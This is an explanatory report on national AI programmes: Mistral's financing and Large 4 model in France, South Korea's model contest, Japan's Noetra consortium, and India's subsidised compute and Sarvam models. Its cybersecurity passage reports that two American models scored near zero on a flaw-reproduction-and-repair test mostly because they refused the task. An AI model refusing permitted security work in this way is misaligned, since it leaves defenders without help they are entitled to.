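The private firm EQT manages the Scaleup Europe Fund, a vehicle of about €5 billion. The European Commission set up the fund so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*).

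The EIB's money would go towards a €3 billion project to install chips in France and Sweden. In *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026), the bank justifies its interest by citing the high upfront cost and uncertainty about demand and how long the equipment will keep its value. Commercial lenders would rather avoid those risks. If the EIB approves the money, the amount will exceed the $830 million loan.

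France also helps smaller developers. The software company LINAGORA trained its Luciole models, the largest with 23 billion parameters, on the public supercomputer Jean Zay. In June 2026 the government announced €655 million of AI investment, a sum that Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) calls derisory compared with American spending.

President Macron has promoted Mistral heavily, and France elects his successor in spring 2027. Mensch told an audience in California in November that the company was not Macron's personal project and that he expected strong European support after the election, according to Boursorama's *Un projet personnel de Macron* (2026). He is probably right, since all five candidates at a debate on December 4 wanted sovereign AI, according to Clubic's *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?* Marine Le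 Pen, the favourite in the polls, would require anyone building a one-gigawatt data centre to add a 250-megawatt one, which Caisse des Dépôts could rent out. Gabriel Attal has made a campaign promise of up to €200 billion over ten years, half of it public, according to Linternaute's *Débat de la présidentielle sur l'IA* (2026). That would be up to €10 billion of public money a year.

### The €109 billion of pledges

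Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Companies and foreign investors pledged most of the money, although Nvidia describes the sum as part of France 2030, a government investment plan. The United Arab Emirates promised €30 billion to €50 billion, the Canadian investment firm Brookfield €20 billion and the cloud company Fluidstack €10 billion. These three foreign pledges made up 55 to 73 percent of the total.

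Some of the money may never arrive. Fluidstack has withdrawn from Mistral's data-centre project near Paris and now concentrates on the American market, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL mobilise 705 millions d’euros pour son data center*. A separate project at Bosquel, in northern France, has been abandoned.

The Emirati pledge is for a 1.4-gigawatt campus that the Abu Dhabi fund MGX is developing with Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia. In June 2026 Nvidia still described the site as planned. The French capacity known to be running is much smaller. Scaleway, a French cloud company, rents out Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Mistral has opened its first data centre.

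### Nuclear electricity

France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power and usually has a large surplus. Its net exports in 2024 were about 89 terawatt-hours, enough to run ten one-gigawatt data centres at full load all year. The MGX campus would use 12 terawatt-hours a year, and Mistral's planned 200 megawatts of capacity would use less than 2.

Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister and another of the candidates, counts this low-carbon supply and France's distance from potential threats among the country's main advantages, according to ABC Color's *El impulso a la IA a nivel europeo separa a Le Pen* (2026). That distance matters more than it did a year ago because Iran has since attacked data centres in the Gulf.

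France can offer a large supply of electricity without having to build power stations first. Its price does not matter much, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Developers still need grid connections and local consent, and residents are contesting projects even in a village in Savoie. Sweden, where Mistral is building its next large site, has similar advantages and a cooler climate.

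### What Mistral has running

Mistral's main site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. In March 2026 seven banks lent it $830 million to install and run 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips there, or about $60,000 per chip. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, calls this the first limited-recourse financing of AI chips in Europe. The lenders in such a deal are repaid mainly from the project's own income and equipment and have only a restricted claim on the rest of the company, so they carry much of the risk that the chips lose value quickly.

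| Site or target | Capacity | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 MW | Operating, at least in part |
| Les Ulis, south of Paris | 10 MW | Announced, due by September 2026 |
| Sweden | 20 MW | €1.2bn committed |
| Target for the end of 2027 | 200 MW | Announced |
| Target for 2030 | Up to 1,000 MW | Announced |

Mistral had been training models at Bruyères-le-Châtel since the start of the year and expected the site to be fully running by the end of the summer, according to Journal du Net's *A son premier sommet, Mistral se mue en full-stack AI company*. Nvidia described the first deployment as operational in June, but with 18,000 chips of an older type, which doesn't match the loan. The firmest evidence is the Large 4 model, which Mistral trained in its own data centres on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, so at least that many chips work.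 Les Ulis is for inference, and w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) gives its planned opening date but was published in May.

EuroHPC counts each Blackwell chip as at least three H100s, so with all 13,800 chips running, Bruyères-le-Châtel would have the computing power of more than 41,000 H100s. That is slightly more than the EU requires of a large gigafactory in its first phase, and Mistral will have reached it about two years before any gigafactory opens.

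The 2027 target is much harder to meet. The three sites in the table total 74 megawatts, so Mistral has to find another 126 in a little over a year. It has announced €4 billion of infrastructure investment, but 200 megawatts would cost about €8.5 billion at the lower of Jensen Huang's estimates. Renting buildings would reduce the upfront cost, and the September share sale helps, but the money announced in May does not look like enough.

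Mistral is selling computing capacity before building it. In August it introduced European Compute Units, which customers buy now and exchange later for computing time. Five customers have committed for about five years with no early exit: ASML, Caisse des Dépôts, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini and the shipping group CMA CGM (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*). Mistral can borrow against these contracts, much as Humain hopes to borrow against its leases. But ASML is also a large shareholder in Mistral and Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the state, so their orders are weaker evidence of market demand than the other three.

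Mistral's most valuable customer may be an American company, Microsoft. In July it announced a multibillion-dollar commitment to use part of Mistral's European capacity, including new Vera Rubin chips (Microsoft, 2026). According to ChannelNews' *Microsoft prêt à engager plusieurs milliards de dollars*, the companies have not disclosed the exact sum, the contract's length or the capacity reserved. Microsoft bought no new shares. The deal brings Mistral revenue, but Europe's main alternative to American AI will rent out some of its scarce chips to an American cloud company.

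### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on October 6 and released the parameters later that month. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Mistral trained it on 3,800 chips with roughly the combined computing power of 11,400 H100s, about half that of Germany's JUPITER supercomputer. Europe's public sector therefore owned enough hardware for a training run of this size, but it lacked a team like Mistral's and was not free to give one developer JUPITER for months.

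The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Mistral's Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives its October scores on an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Developer | Index score | Total parameters | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | 46 | 1.0 trillion | $0.13 |
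| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 45 | 753 billion | $2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 44 | 2.8 trillion | $2.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai, China | 42 | 320 billion | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 39 | 552 billion | $0.27 |
| Large 4 (preview) | Mistral, France | 38 | 1.05 trillion | $1.13 |

MiMo-V2.6-Pro is the most awkward comparison for Mistral because it is about the same size, scores eight points higher and costs about a ninth as much per task at list prices.

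Large 4 does best in cybersecurity. It scored 82 percent on a test in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then fix it, the highest result of any model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0 and 1 percent, but mostly because they refused the task. On a second security test, where refusals mattered less, Large 4 scored 51 percent, against 63 for GPT-6 Astra and 68 for xAI's Grok 4.7. A security team that needs a model to attack its own software may still prefer Large 4, because the team can run it privately and no supplier can withdraw it.

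The French technology site Frandroid estimates that Mistral is 8 to 10.5 months behind the Americans, according to HeadTopics' *Mistral AI*, which relays the figures. Frandroid's *Mistral AI face à OpenAI, Google et Anthropic* (Rozier, 2026) checks a claim by Le Pen that the gap was six to eight months. The site combines its own tests with an overall score and looks up when an American model first reached Large 4's level of 85.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on February 5, 2026, eight months before the preview of Large 4. GPT-5.2 had come close in December 2025, with almost 84 points. The developer Simon Willison had estimated a gap of about six months. The Chinese model Kimi K3 reached 85 points in mid-July, almost three months before the Large 4 preview.

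Eight months is a reasonable estimate of Mistral's lag behind American labs on the day of the launch, but the lag grows until Mistral's next release. On December 5, Mistral's best model matched a level Anthropic had reached ten months earlier. American companies broke the record for closed models nine times in 2026, while Mistral released one large model.

Large 4's successor, Large 5, is reportedly in training. Frandroid calculates that it would need about 100 points in March 2027, or 104 in June, to be six months behind. Mistral gained 20 points in the eleven months between Large 3 and Large 4, or 1.8 a month. To reach those scores, it would now have to gain 2.4 to 3 a month.

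### Living behind the frontier

Mistral's business does not depend on catching up with the American frontier labs. Many of its customers run its models on their own machines because they want control over their data and certainty of access. The American order of June 2026, which cut off access to Anthropic's best models, strengthened the case for doing so. Mistral opened its Singapore hub the day after new American licensing rules for chip exports to Singapore took effect. It reports growing demand from governments and regulated industries there.

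Mistral can also afford to follow the frontier labs so far. At the price per chip implied by the bank loan, the 3,800 chips used to train Large 4 cost about $230 million, and Mistral can reuse them. The experiments and salaries cost more, but a company that has just raised €3 billion can cover them.

If the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, a developer that wants to stay eight months behind still has to increase its spending at the same rate. If Mistral's revenue reaches $1 billion this year, it will be about two and a half times the $400 million reported in July. That growth would be fast enough, but Mistral would have to repeat it every year, and its American rivals have so much more revenue that they can spend far more on research without outside help.

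Some of what the pessimists predict has already happened. Mistral is specialising in industrial engineering, with Airbus, BMW and ASML as partners, and in May it bought Emmi AI, an Austrian company that builds models of physical processes. It relies on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for a large contract. But there is no sign of a sale, and Mensch says the company is preparing to list its shares, probably in Europe, though not this year. Specialising also need not mean giving up general models, since Mistral builds its specialised models on Large 4.

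Chinese competition is probably the greater threat to Mistral's sales. A bank or ministry that rules out American suppliers can still choose GLM-5.3, which scores higher than Mistral's Large 4 and can also run on the buyer's own servers in Europe. Mistral acknowledged the demand for Chinese models when it announced, in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, that it would host an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, alongside its own.

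Mistral could make money by hosting other developers' models and stop paying to train its own. Mensch rejects this because customers want a guarantee of a better model in a year's time, and Mistral can only promise that if it trains the model itself. A company that has downloaded GLM-5.3 has no such promise from Z.ai. A defence ministry may accept a model that scores seven points lower on an index in return for that guarantee. An ordinary business that wants cheap software help has less reason to pay for it, at least while Chinese developers keep releasing their best models.

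## South Korea and Japan: subsidies for home-trained models

South Korea and Japan also want large models trained at home, and both began by supporting several developers. South Korea's science ministry set up a contest in which companies compete for chips and the weakest are eliminated. Japan's industry ministry gave smaller subsidies to many developers, then in June 2026 chose one consortium for a project worth up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion).

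### South Korea's contest

South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project began in June 2025. The ministry picked five teams, each led by a company, to train general-purpose models from scratch, and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained. The models were meant to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

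Teams get chips, data and the official title of "K-AI" developer. In the second half of 2026 each remaining team has about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, up from about 768 in the first half. Renting these chips for six months costs 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, according to an official quoted in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026).

In both rounds so far, benchmark tests counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user ratings for 25.

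| Team leader | January 2026 | August 2026 | Position in early December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LG AI Research | Through, in first place | Through | In the third round |
| SK Telecom | Through | Through | In the third round |
| Upstage | Through | Through | In the third round |
| Motif Technologies | Joined in February | Eliminated | Out |
| Naver Cloud | Eliminated | – | Out |
| NC AI | Eliminated | – | Out |

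The ministry dropped Naver Cloud, one of the favourites, because it had fine-tuned existing foreign models instead of training its own, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. Naver did not appeal. The ministry had meant to keep four teams, so it reopened one place. Naver and NC AI declined to apply, as did Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist. An industry insider told Korea JoongAng Daily, in *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), that many companies saw little to gain for the risk. The Korea Herald's *Motif Technologies joins sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that the place went to Motif, a start-up working with the university KAIST.

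The rule against foreign models still allows teams to use foreign technology. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom's second entry, A.X K2, uses a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek to process long texts with less computation, and part of its training data came from other developers' open models. Teams may not start from someone else's parameters, so Korean engineers have to run the whole training process themselves, which is probably the main thing the ministry is paying for.

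### How the best-scoring model lost

Motif's elimination in August was odd because Artificial Analysis had scored its model, Motif 3, above those of the three companies that survived. On the general index, Motif 3 had 47 points, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31 (서, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'*). The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

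But the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth at most 4 points in the contest. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had done less well on usability and practical application. The margin was small. SK Telecom scored 70.6 points and Upstage 69.9, and the average of all four teams was 68.9, so Motif must have scored between about 65 and 67.5.

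Critics had also suspected teams of tuning their models to the published tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would use foreign indices only as a pass mark, or give them a weight of 20 to 30 percent. He argues in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게*, that a higher weight would optimise the national budget for a foreign leaderboard. The contest's 25 points are within his range, and a ministry that wants 95 percent of frontier performance needs some outside measure of it.

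The third round will produce two finalists in February 2027, and the ministry has promised each of them 1,000 chips for the rest of that year.

### The computing behind A.X K1

SK Telecom has published unusually full details of its first entry, A.X K1, so the model is a good example of how outsiders can estimate a training run.

The model is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 192 small networks, and the model picks eight of them for each token, plus one that is always on. That is why only 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters are active at a time. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token comes from the two steps of training. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations. For A.X K1, that gives:

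6 × 33 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The company's planned hardware gives a similar estimate. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) assumed 1,024 H200 chips, each performing 384 trillion operations a second for 75 days, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total.

The chips were slower than that. In the first configuration, each performed only 95 trillion operations a second because exchanging data took too much time. Engineers rearranged the work and used less precise numbers, which raised the rate to 302 trillion. This was still a fifth below the plan, so SK Telecom added 512 chips within days of starting. At the final rate, 1,536 chips could have done 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the 73 days of training. The rule of six gives about two-thirds of that. The slow start and interruptions probably explain much of the difference, and the rule also leaves out some calculations.

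American labs don't publish the training compute of their current models. If the largest training runs have grown 3.7-fold a year since GPT-4, the pace Belfield thought possible, they reached about 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. That would be 500 times A.X K1's total, but this is an extrapolation and the true multiple could be quite different.

### Test scores

SK Telecom compared A.X K1 with two Chinese open-weight models from 2025. The table shows seven of the tests, all run with the models reasoning at length before answering.

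| Test | Subject | A.X K1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 75.8 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science | 74.0 | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| AA-LCR | Long documents | 36.0 | 53.3 | 54.3 |
| KMMLU | General knowledge in Korean | 80.2 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| KMMLU-Pro | Professional knowledge in Korean | 68.1 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
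| KoBALT | Korean language | 48.8 | 59.7 | 59.2 |

The mathematics result is good for a model trained in four months on a small budget, but A.X K1 beat both Chinese models on only one of the five tests of Korean knowledge and language in SK Telecom's report. A Korean ministry that only wanted a model with good Korean could have downloaded GLM-4.6 instead.

A.X K2, from August 2026, is much better than A.X K1. SK Telecom reports gains of more than 30 percentage points on some tests and says the model leads the open-weight models it was compared with on KMMLU-Pro. By the rule of six, training it took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than A.X K1 required. The improvement came largely from better data. The engineers had 16.2 trillion tokens available but could train on only about half, so they kept the most useful ones.

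The frontier has moved faster than South Korea's models. On December 2, Upstage's Solar Pro 4 had 14 points on Artificial Analysis's index, A.X K2 had 9 and LG's K-EXAONE had 8, against 66 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. Solar Pro 4's score was about 21 percent of Claude Fable 5.2's, far short of 95 percent. Artificial Analysis has changed its tests since August, so A.X K2's drop from 35 to 9 doesn't mean the model got worse. Motif is missing from the new ranking.

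LG has a stronger case with its newer K-EXAONE 2.5. In four published tests of agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, it beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on three by a point or two but lost to GLM-5.3 on three. LG measured these scores itself, and Flash is DeepSeek's lightweight model, as 이 points out in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다*.

The government is also guaranteeing some use of Korean models. On December 15 it will launch "AI for all", a set of public chatbots and agents from teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). At least half of each team's model use must come from its own Korean models and another 30 percent from other Korean companies' models. Officials claim that the service performs 90 percent as well as foreign paid services. They have not explained how they measured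 this, and the foreign models that teams may use for the remainder could account for some of that performance.

### The 260,000 chips

In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply up to 260,000 chips to South Korea. The buyers are the government, Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and Naver Cloud, and each is to build its own computing centre, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia reaffirms planned GPU supply to S. Korea despite Huang's exit* (2026). If all 260,000 are Blackwell chips, they will have more computing power than the combined minimum for all seven European gigafactories.

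Published delivery figures exist only for the government's part. Soha's *Nvidia giữ cam kết cung cấp 260.000 GPU cho Hàn Quốc* gives them as of mid-November, in B200 equivalents.

| Chips | Number | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought by the government, received | About 21,000 | Delivered |
| Bought by the government, outstanding | About 14,000 | Due in early 2027 |
| National AI Computing Centre | About 15,000 | Being arranged |
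| Companies' share of the plan | Up to about 210,000 | Announced |

About 8 percent of the total is confirmed to have arrived. Delivered chips are not always in use, but at least 10,000 were by early November, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026).

The government must divide its chips among universities, research institutes, companies and its own projects. Each contest team's 1,000 chips are less than 5 percent of those delivered so far. The companies will presumably use most of theirs for their own businesses, so the large national total will not give any one developer the resources of a frontier lab.

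### A second project for a stronger model

The ministry now accepts that the contest cannot reach the frontier. Ryu said in October that a thousand chips per team were too few to keep up, and that companies and experts agreed that resources needed to be concentrated. The contest will continue with more emphasis on models for particular industries, and a separate frontier project starts in March 2027.

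The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in the new project as equity, so that the public shares in any profit, and private investors must match it. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that one option is a special company that brings together the country's leading developers. The money has been budgeted but not spent. *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the 2027 budget, which parliament passed on December 2, includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent. That amount is consistent with the plan.

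Most of it, 3.85 trillion won, is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and 800 billion won is for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*. That is about $285,000 per chip, nearly five times the price per chip implied by Mistral's bank loan. The chip budget presumably also covers much else, such as servers, networks and running costs.

At EuroHPC's conversion rate, 10,000 Vera Rubin chips equal about 73,000 H100s, or 47 times the computing power SK Telecom had for A.X K1. In 73 days they could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is over four times the compute used to train GPT-4, but about a tenth of the 10²⁷ FLOP that the largest training runs may have reached this year.

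Ryu told reporters that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies would be "unrealistic" (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). He aims instead for a model close to China's best open ones. That seems possible as far as chips are concerned. Mistral trained Large 4 with about a sixth of this computing power and came within eight points of the best Chinese open model on the October index. But the Korean chips have yet to arrive, and the Chinese models will improve in the meantime.

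Others doubt that South Korea needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the contest's winners without a purpose. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University notes that the contest was also meant to produce a frontier model, and wants the government to define its new goal first. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports both views. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replies that industry also needs cheaper, faster and more specialised models. He is right that industry needs them, but a good frontier model is often the easiest starting point for making small ones.

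### Japan's broad subsidies

Japan's industry ministry, METI, started by supporting many companies at once. Its cloud programme pays part of the cost of AI computers that Japanese companies buy to rent out. In 2024 it approved up to 50.1 billion yen for the cloud company Sakura Internet and up to 42.1 billion yen for SoftBank. A second programme, GENIAC, has subsidised model developers' computing bills since February 2024. It runs in rounds and supports start-ups and research institutes as well as large companies.

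GENIAC helped finance two large models trained from scratch in 2024. Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B, which has 100 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens. The National Institute of Informatics trained a 172-billion-parameter model on about 2.1 trillion. Both models use all their parameters for every token, so the rule of six gives 1.2 × 10²⁴ and 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Japan had therefore completed a training run as large as A.X K1's about a year before South Korea did. Neither model came near the frontier, and two trillion tokens is very little text for models of that size.

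Even with the new trillion-yen project, the awards above total about $7 billion, less than a quarter of the announced cost of Stargate UAE's first phase. That is too little to explain why Japan ranks beside the UAE in CNAS's count of disclosed investment. Japan's total probably includes broader announcements, such as the government's November 2024 plan for more than 10 trillion yen of public support for AI and chips by fiscal 2030. Much of the chip money is for factories, especially those of Rapidus, a new company that wants to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. These subsidies may eventually reduce Japan's dependence on Taiwan, but they don't give model developers any computing power now.

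### One consortium for a trillion yen

Plans for a single large domestic model emerged in late 2025. In April 2026 SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony founded a company to build it, with Nippon Steel, Kobe Steel and the three largest banks as further investors, according to News On Japan's *Four Companies Form New Firm for Domestic AI Development*. On June 30 METI chose their consortium, Noetra, for public support.

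Noetra can receive up to 1 trillion yen over five years. Chen (2026) reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* that METI has awarded 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) for fiscal 2026 and that the rest depends on progress. If Noetra spent the whole first award on chips at the price implied by Mistral's loan, it could buy about 40,000. That is several times the number in South Korea's frontier project, though Noetra's chips would be an older generation.

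Noetra's model is for "physical AI", which controls robots and machines. It is due to have about a trillion parameters by the end of the decade, according to The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*. Mistral's Large 4 is already that big, so the target would be far too late for a general chatbot, but in physical AI the number of parameters matters less than data about how machines behave. Honda and the steelmakers have such data from their own factories and don't want to send it to foreign servers. All processing is to take place in Japan, including at a data centre SoftBank is building in a former Sharp screen factory in Sakai, near Osaka.

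SoftBank is a strange leader for a project meant to reduce dependence on American AI, because it is also OpenAI's partner in Stargate. That partnership gives it experience with very large data centres, but it also means SoftBank profits if Japanese companies keep using OpenAI.

### What a contest buys

South Korea's contest has been cheap. The chips for all three teams cost the state about $90 million for six months, and the companies covered many of the other costs. The ministry got four large models within about a year, delivered on fixed dates and with scores that outsiders could compare. Under a broad subsidy like GENIAC, a developer can take the money without being tested against a direct rival.

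The contest also found Motif, a small start-up that outscored LG and SK Telecom on the index within six months of joining but was then eliminated. Ryu admits that elimination has left companies with a stigma, and he has offered Motif no help beyond the programmes open to everyone. Naver and Kakao, two of the country's biggest internet companies, will not compete. GENIAC avoids this problem because a company that misses one round can apply for the next.

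Both methods divide the chips, so both governments are now turning to a single large project. Companies that lost South Korea's contest could still take part in its project, since Ryu wants it open to companies outside the contest, although the two finalists will get the first offer. Japan went straight to a consortium of established companies, which saved time but left METI without a rival to compare Noetra with.

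South Korea now wants a general model close to China's best, partly for national security and defence against cyberattacks. Japan, whose workforce is shrinking, wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). This goal puts Japan in less direct competition with the American labs' main products and lets its manufacturers contribute more. Noetra has not yet released a model.

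## India and the United Kingdom: public computing time for domestic developers

India and the United Kingdom spread computing time among many more start-ups, researchers and public bodies than South Korea does, which gives its contest chips to three teams. India pays part of the hourly price of renting privately owned chips, while Britain funds public supercomputers and offers free time on them.

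### How the IndiaAI Mission pays for chips

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion) over five years. The mission allocates 45.6 billion rupees to computing, 19.7 billion to domestic models and 19.4 billion to finance for start-ups, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026).

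Rather than buy most of the chips itself, the Indian government has cloud companies bid to supply them at an hourly price, and the lowest bid sets the price for each type. Approved users get a 40 percent discount, and the government pays the cloud company the difference. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that after three rounds of bidding, the average price was about 115 rupees an hour and an Nvidia H100 cost about 140 rupees ($1.47). The discount brings the H100 down to about 84 rupees. The average user pays about 65 rupees ($0.70), roughly a third of the global average, according to Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW*.

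In early 2026 the programme had 38,231 chips from 14 providers. By June it had more than 45,000, and Outlook Respawn (2026) reports about 62,000 chips across the mission's wider ecosystem. Both figures are well short of the 100,000 that the mission's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, expected by the end of the year (The Indian Express, *India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*, 2026). Some of the chips may not be working yet because two providers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, have had installation delays.

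### Why many of the chips are idle

By August the government had approved 237 projects and granted them 9.3 million chip-hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 45,000 chips running together could supply that in less than nine days. The total may leave out time for the developers of national models, which the government lists separately. Still, a senior official told Business Standard in October that uptake was too low, and the research firm Rhodium Group has put the unused share at nearly 80 percent.

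The government pays only when somebody uses a chip, so low use means low spending. At 46 rupees an hour, the subsidy for all 9.3 million hours is about 430 million rupees, or 1 percent of the computing budget. The whole mission spent 193 million rupees in the year to March 2025. The government then budgeted 20 billion for the following year, cut that to 8 billion, and has allocated 10 billion for the current year.

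Rhodium blames weak demand. India's big IT companies mostly deploy other people's AI and prefer global clouds, few start-ups train models, and Indian AI start-ups raised only $1.3 billion last year. Discounted chips do little to solve these problems. But the government has also made its chips harder to use than necessary. Outlook Respawn describes strict eligibility rules, uncertain renewals and a seven-day limit on leases for some fine-tuning work.

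Officials now want providers to sell spare computing time abroad at commercial prices. The government also plans to buy five years of computing time on the next 10,000 chips in advance and pass it on to users, which moves the risk from providers to the state. The purchase would come to 438 million chip-hours and cost 50 billion rupees at the average price so far. That is more than the mission's entire computing budget, so users' fees would have to cover a large part of the cost. If four-fifths of the hours went unused, those fees would bring in only about 6 billion rupees.

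### Sarvam and BharatGen

Sarvam AI, a Bangalore start-up, is the best-known developer that the mission supports. It trained two models from scratch in India on subsidised chips and released them with open weights in early 2026. BharatGen, another state-backed developer, has made smaller ones, which *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes in a survey of Indian-language models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens |
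| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | About 10 billion | 12 trillion |
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion |
| BharatGen Param2 | 17 billion | 2.4 billion | – |
| BharatGen PARAM-1 | 2.9 billion | – | – |

The rule of six puts Sarvam 105B's training compute at about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, around a third as much as South Korea's A.X K1. At the speed SK Telecom's chips reached, training would take about 660,000 chip-hours and cost about $600,000 at the discounted H100 price. These estimates cover only the final run.

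In April, Sarvam 105B scored 18 points on Artificial Analysis's general index, and Sarvam 30B scored 12. Two models close in size to Sarvam 105B scored higher, with 23 points for China's GLM-4.5-Air and 33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. According to Artificial Analysis's *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), Sarvam 105B solved 1.5 percent of a set of hard computer tasks, compared with 20.5 percent for GLM-4.5-Air. Sarvam 105B also tended to make up answers when it should have declined to answer.

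Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports more favourable results. The larger model beats GLM-4.5-Air by 12 points on a programming test but loses by almost 13 on fixing faults in real software. Its strongest result is in Indian languages, where it won 90 percent of comparisons with other models. Sarvam designed this test by translating 110 English questions into 22 languages, and a Google model judged the answers. Independent confirmation would help, but a national developer has its best chance of an advantage in Indian languages. Sarvam also splits Indian words into fewer tokens than other open models do, which makes each answer cheaper to produce.

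Schools and health services are starting to use Sarvam's technology. Joshi describes rural patients who get medical advice and book appointments through WhatsApp. BharatGen's Param2 covers English and the same 22 languages and can operate other software, but its public uses are less well documented.

In November Sarvam began selling access to Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's, on servers in India. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) reports that this caused an online backlash. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that the service, Token Factory, runs on unsubsidised chips the company obtained privately, according to CIOL's *Sarvam AI Defends Foreign Model Hosting, Says Token Factory Uses Private GPU* (2026). The ministry had no objection, and its top official, S. Krishnan, said AI companies need revenue.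 Aryan's *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the state is also supporting Sarvam's work towards a trillion-parameter model.

Sarvam says that Token Factory processes more than 450 billion tokens a day through a single DeepSeek model, most of them repeated text that needs little new computation (Asianet Newsable's *Sarvam AI Co-founder Clarifies Use of Chinese Models Amid Controversy*). If so, Indian businesses want AI that runs in India, but many don't need an Indian model.

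### An Emirati supercomputer under Indian rules

India has also found a company linked to a foreign government to pay for a large computer. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, the Abu Dhabi company G42 agreed to set up a national supercomputer in India with the American chip company Cerebras and the Emirati university MBZUAI. The partners formalised the deal in May, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited Abu Dhabi.

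The machine is to perform 8 exaflops, or 8 billion billion operations a second. If that figure refers to the low-precision arithmetic used for AI, the machine would match roughly 8,000 H100s. Emirati investors will pay for it and Cerebras will supply the chips. It will contribute to the IndiaAI Mission and operate under Indian law, including rules that require operators to store data in India. As of June, the parties had agreed to the project but the computer was not yet working.

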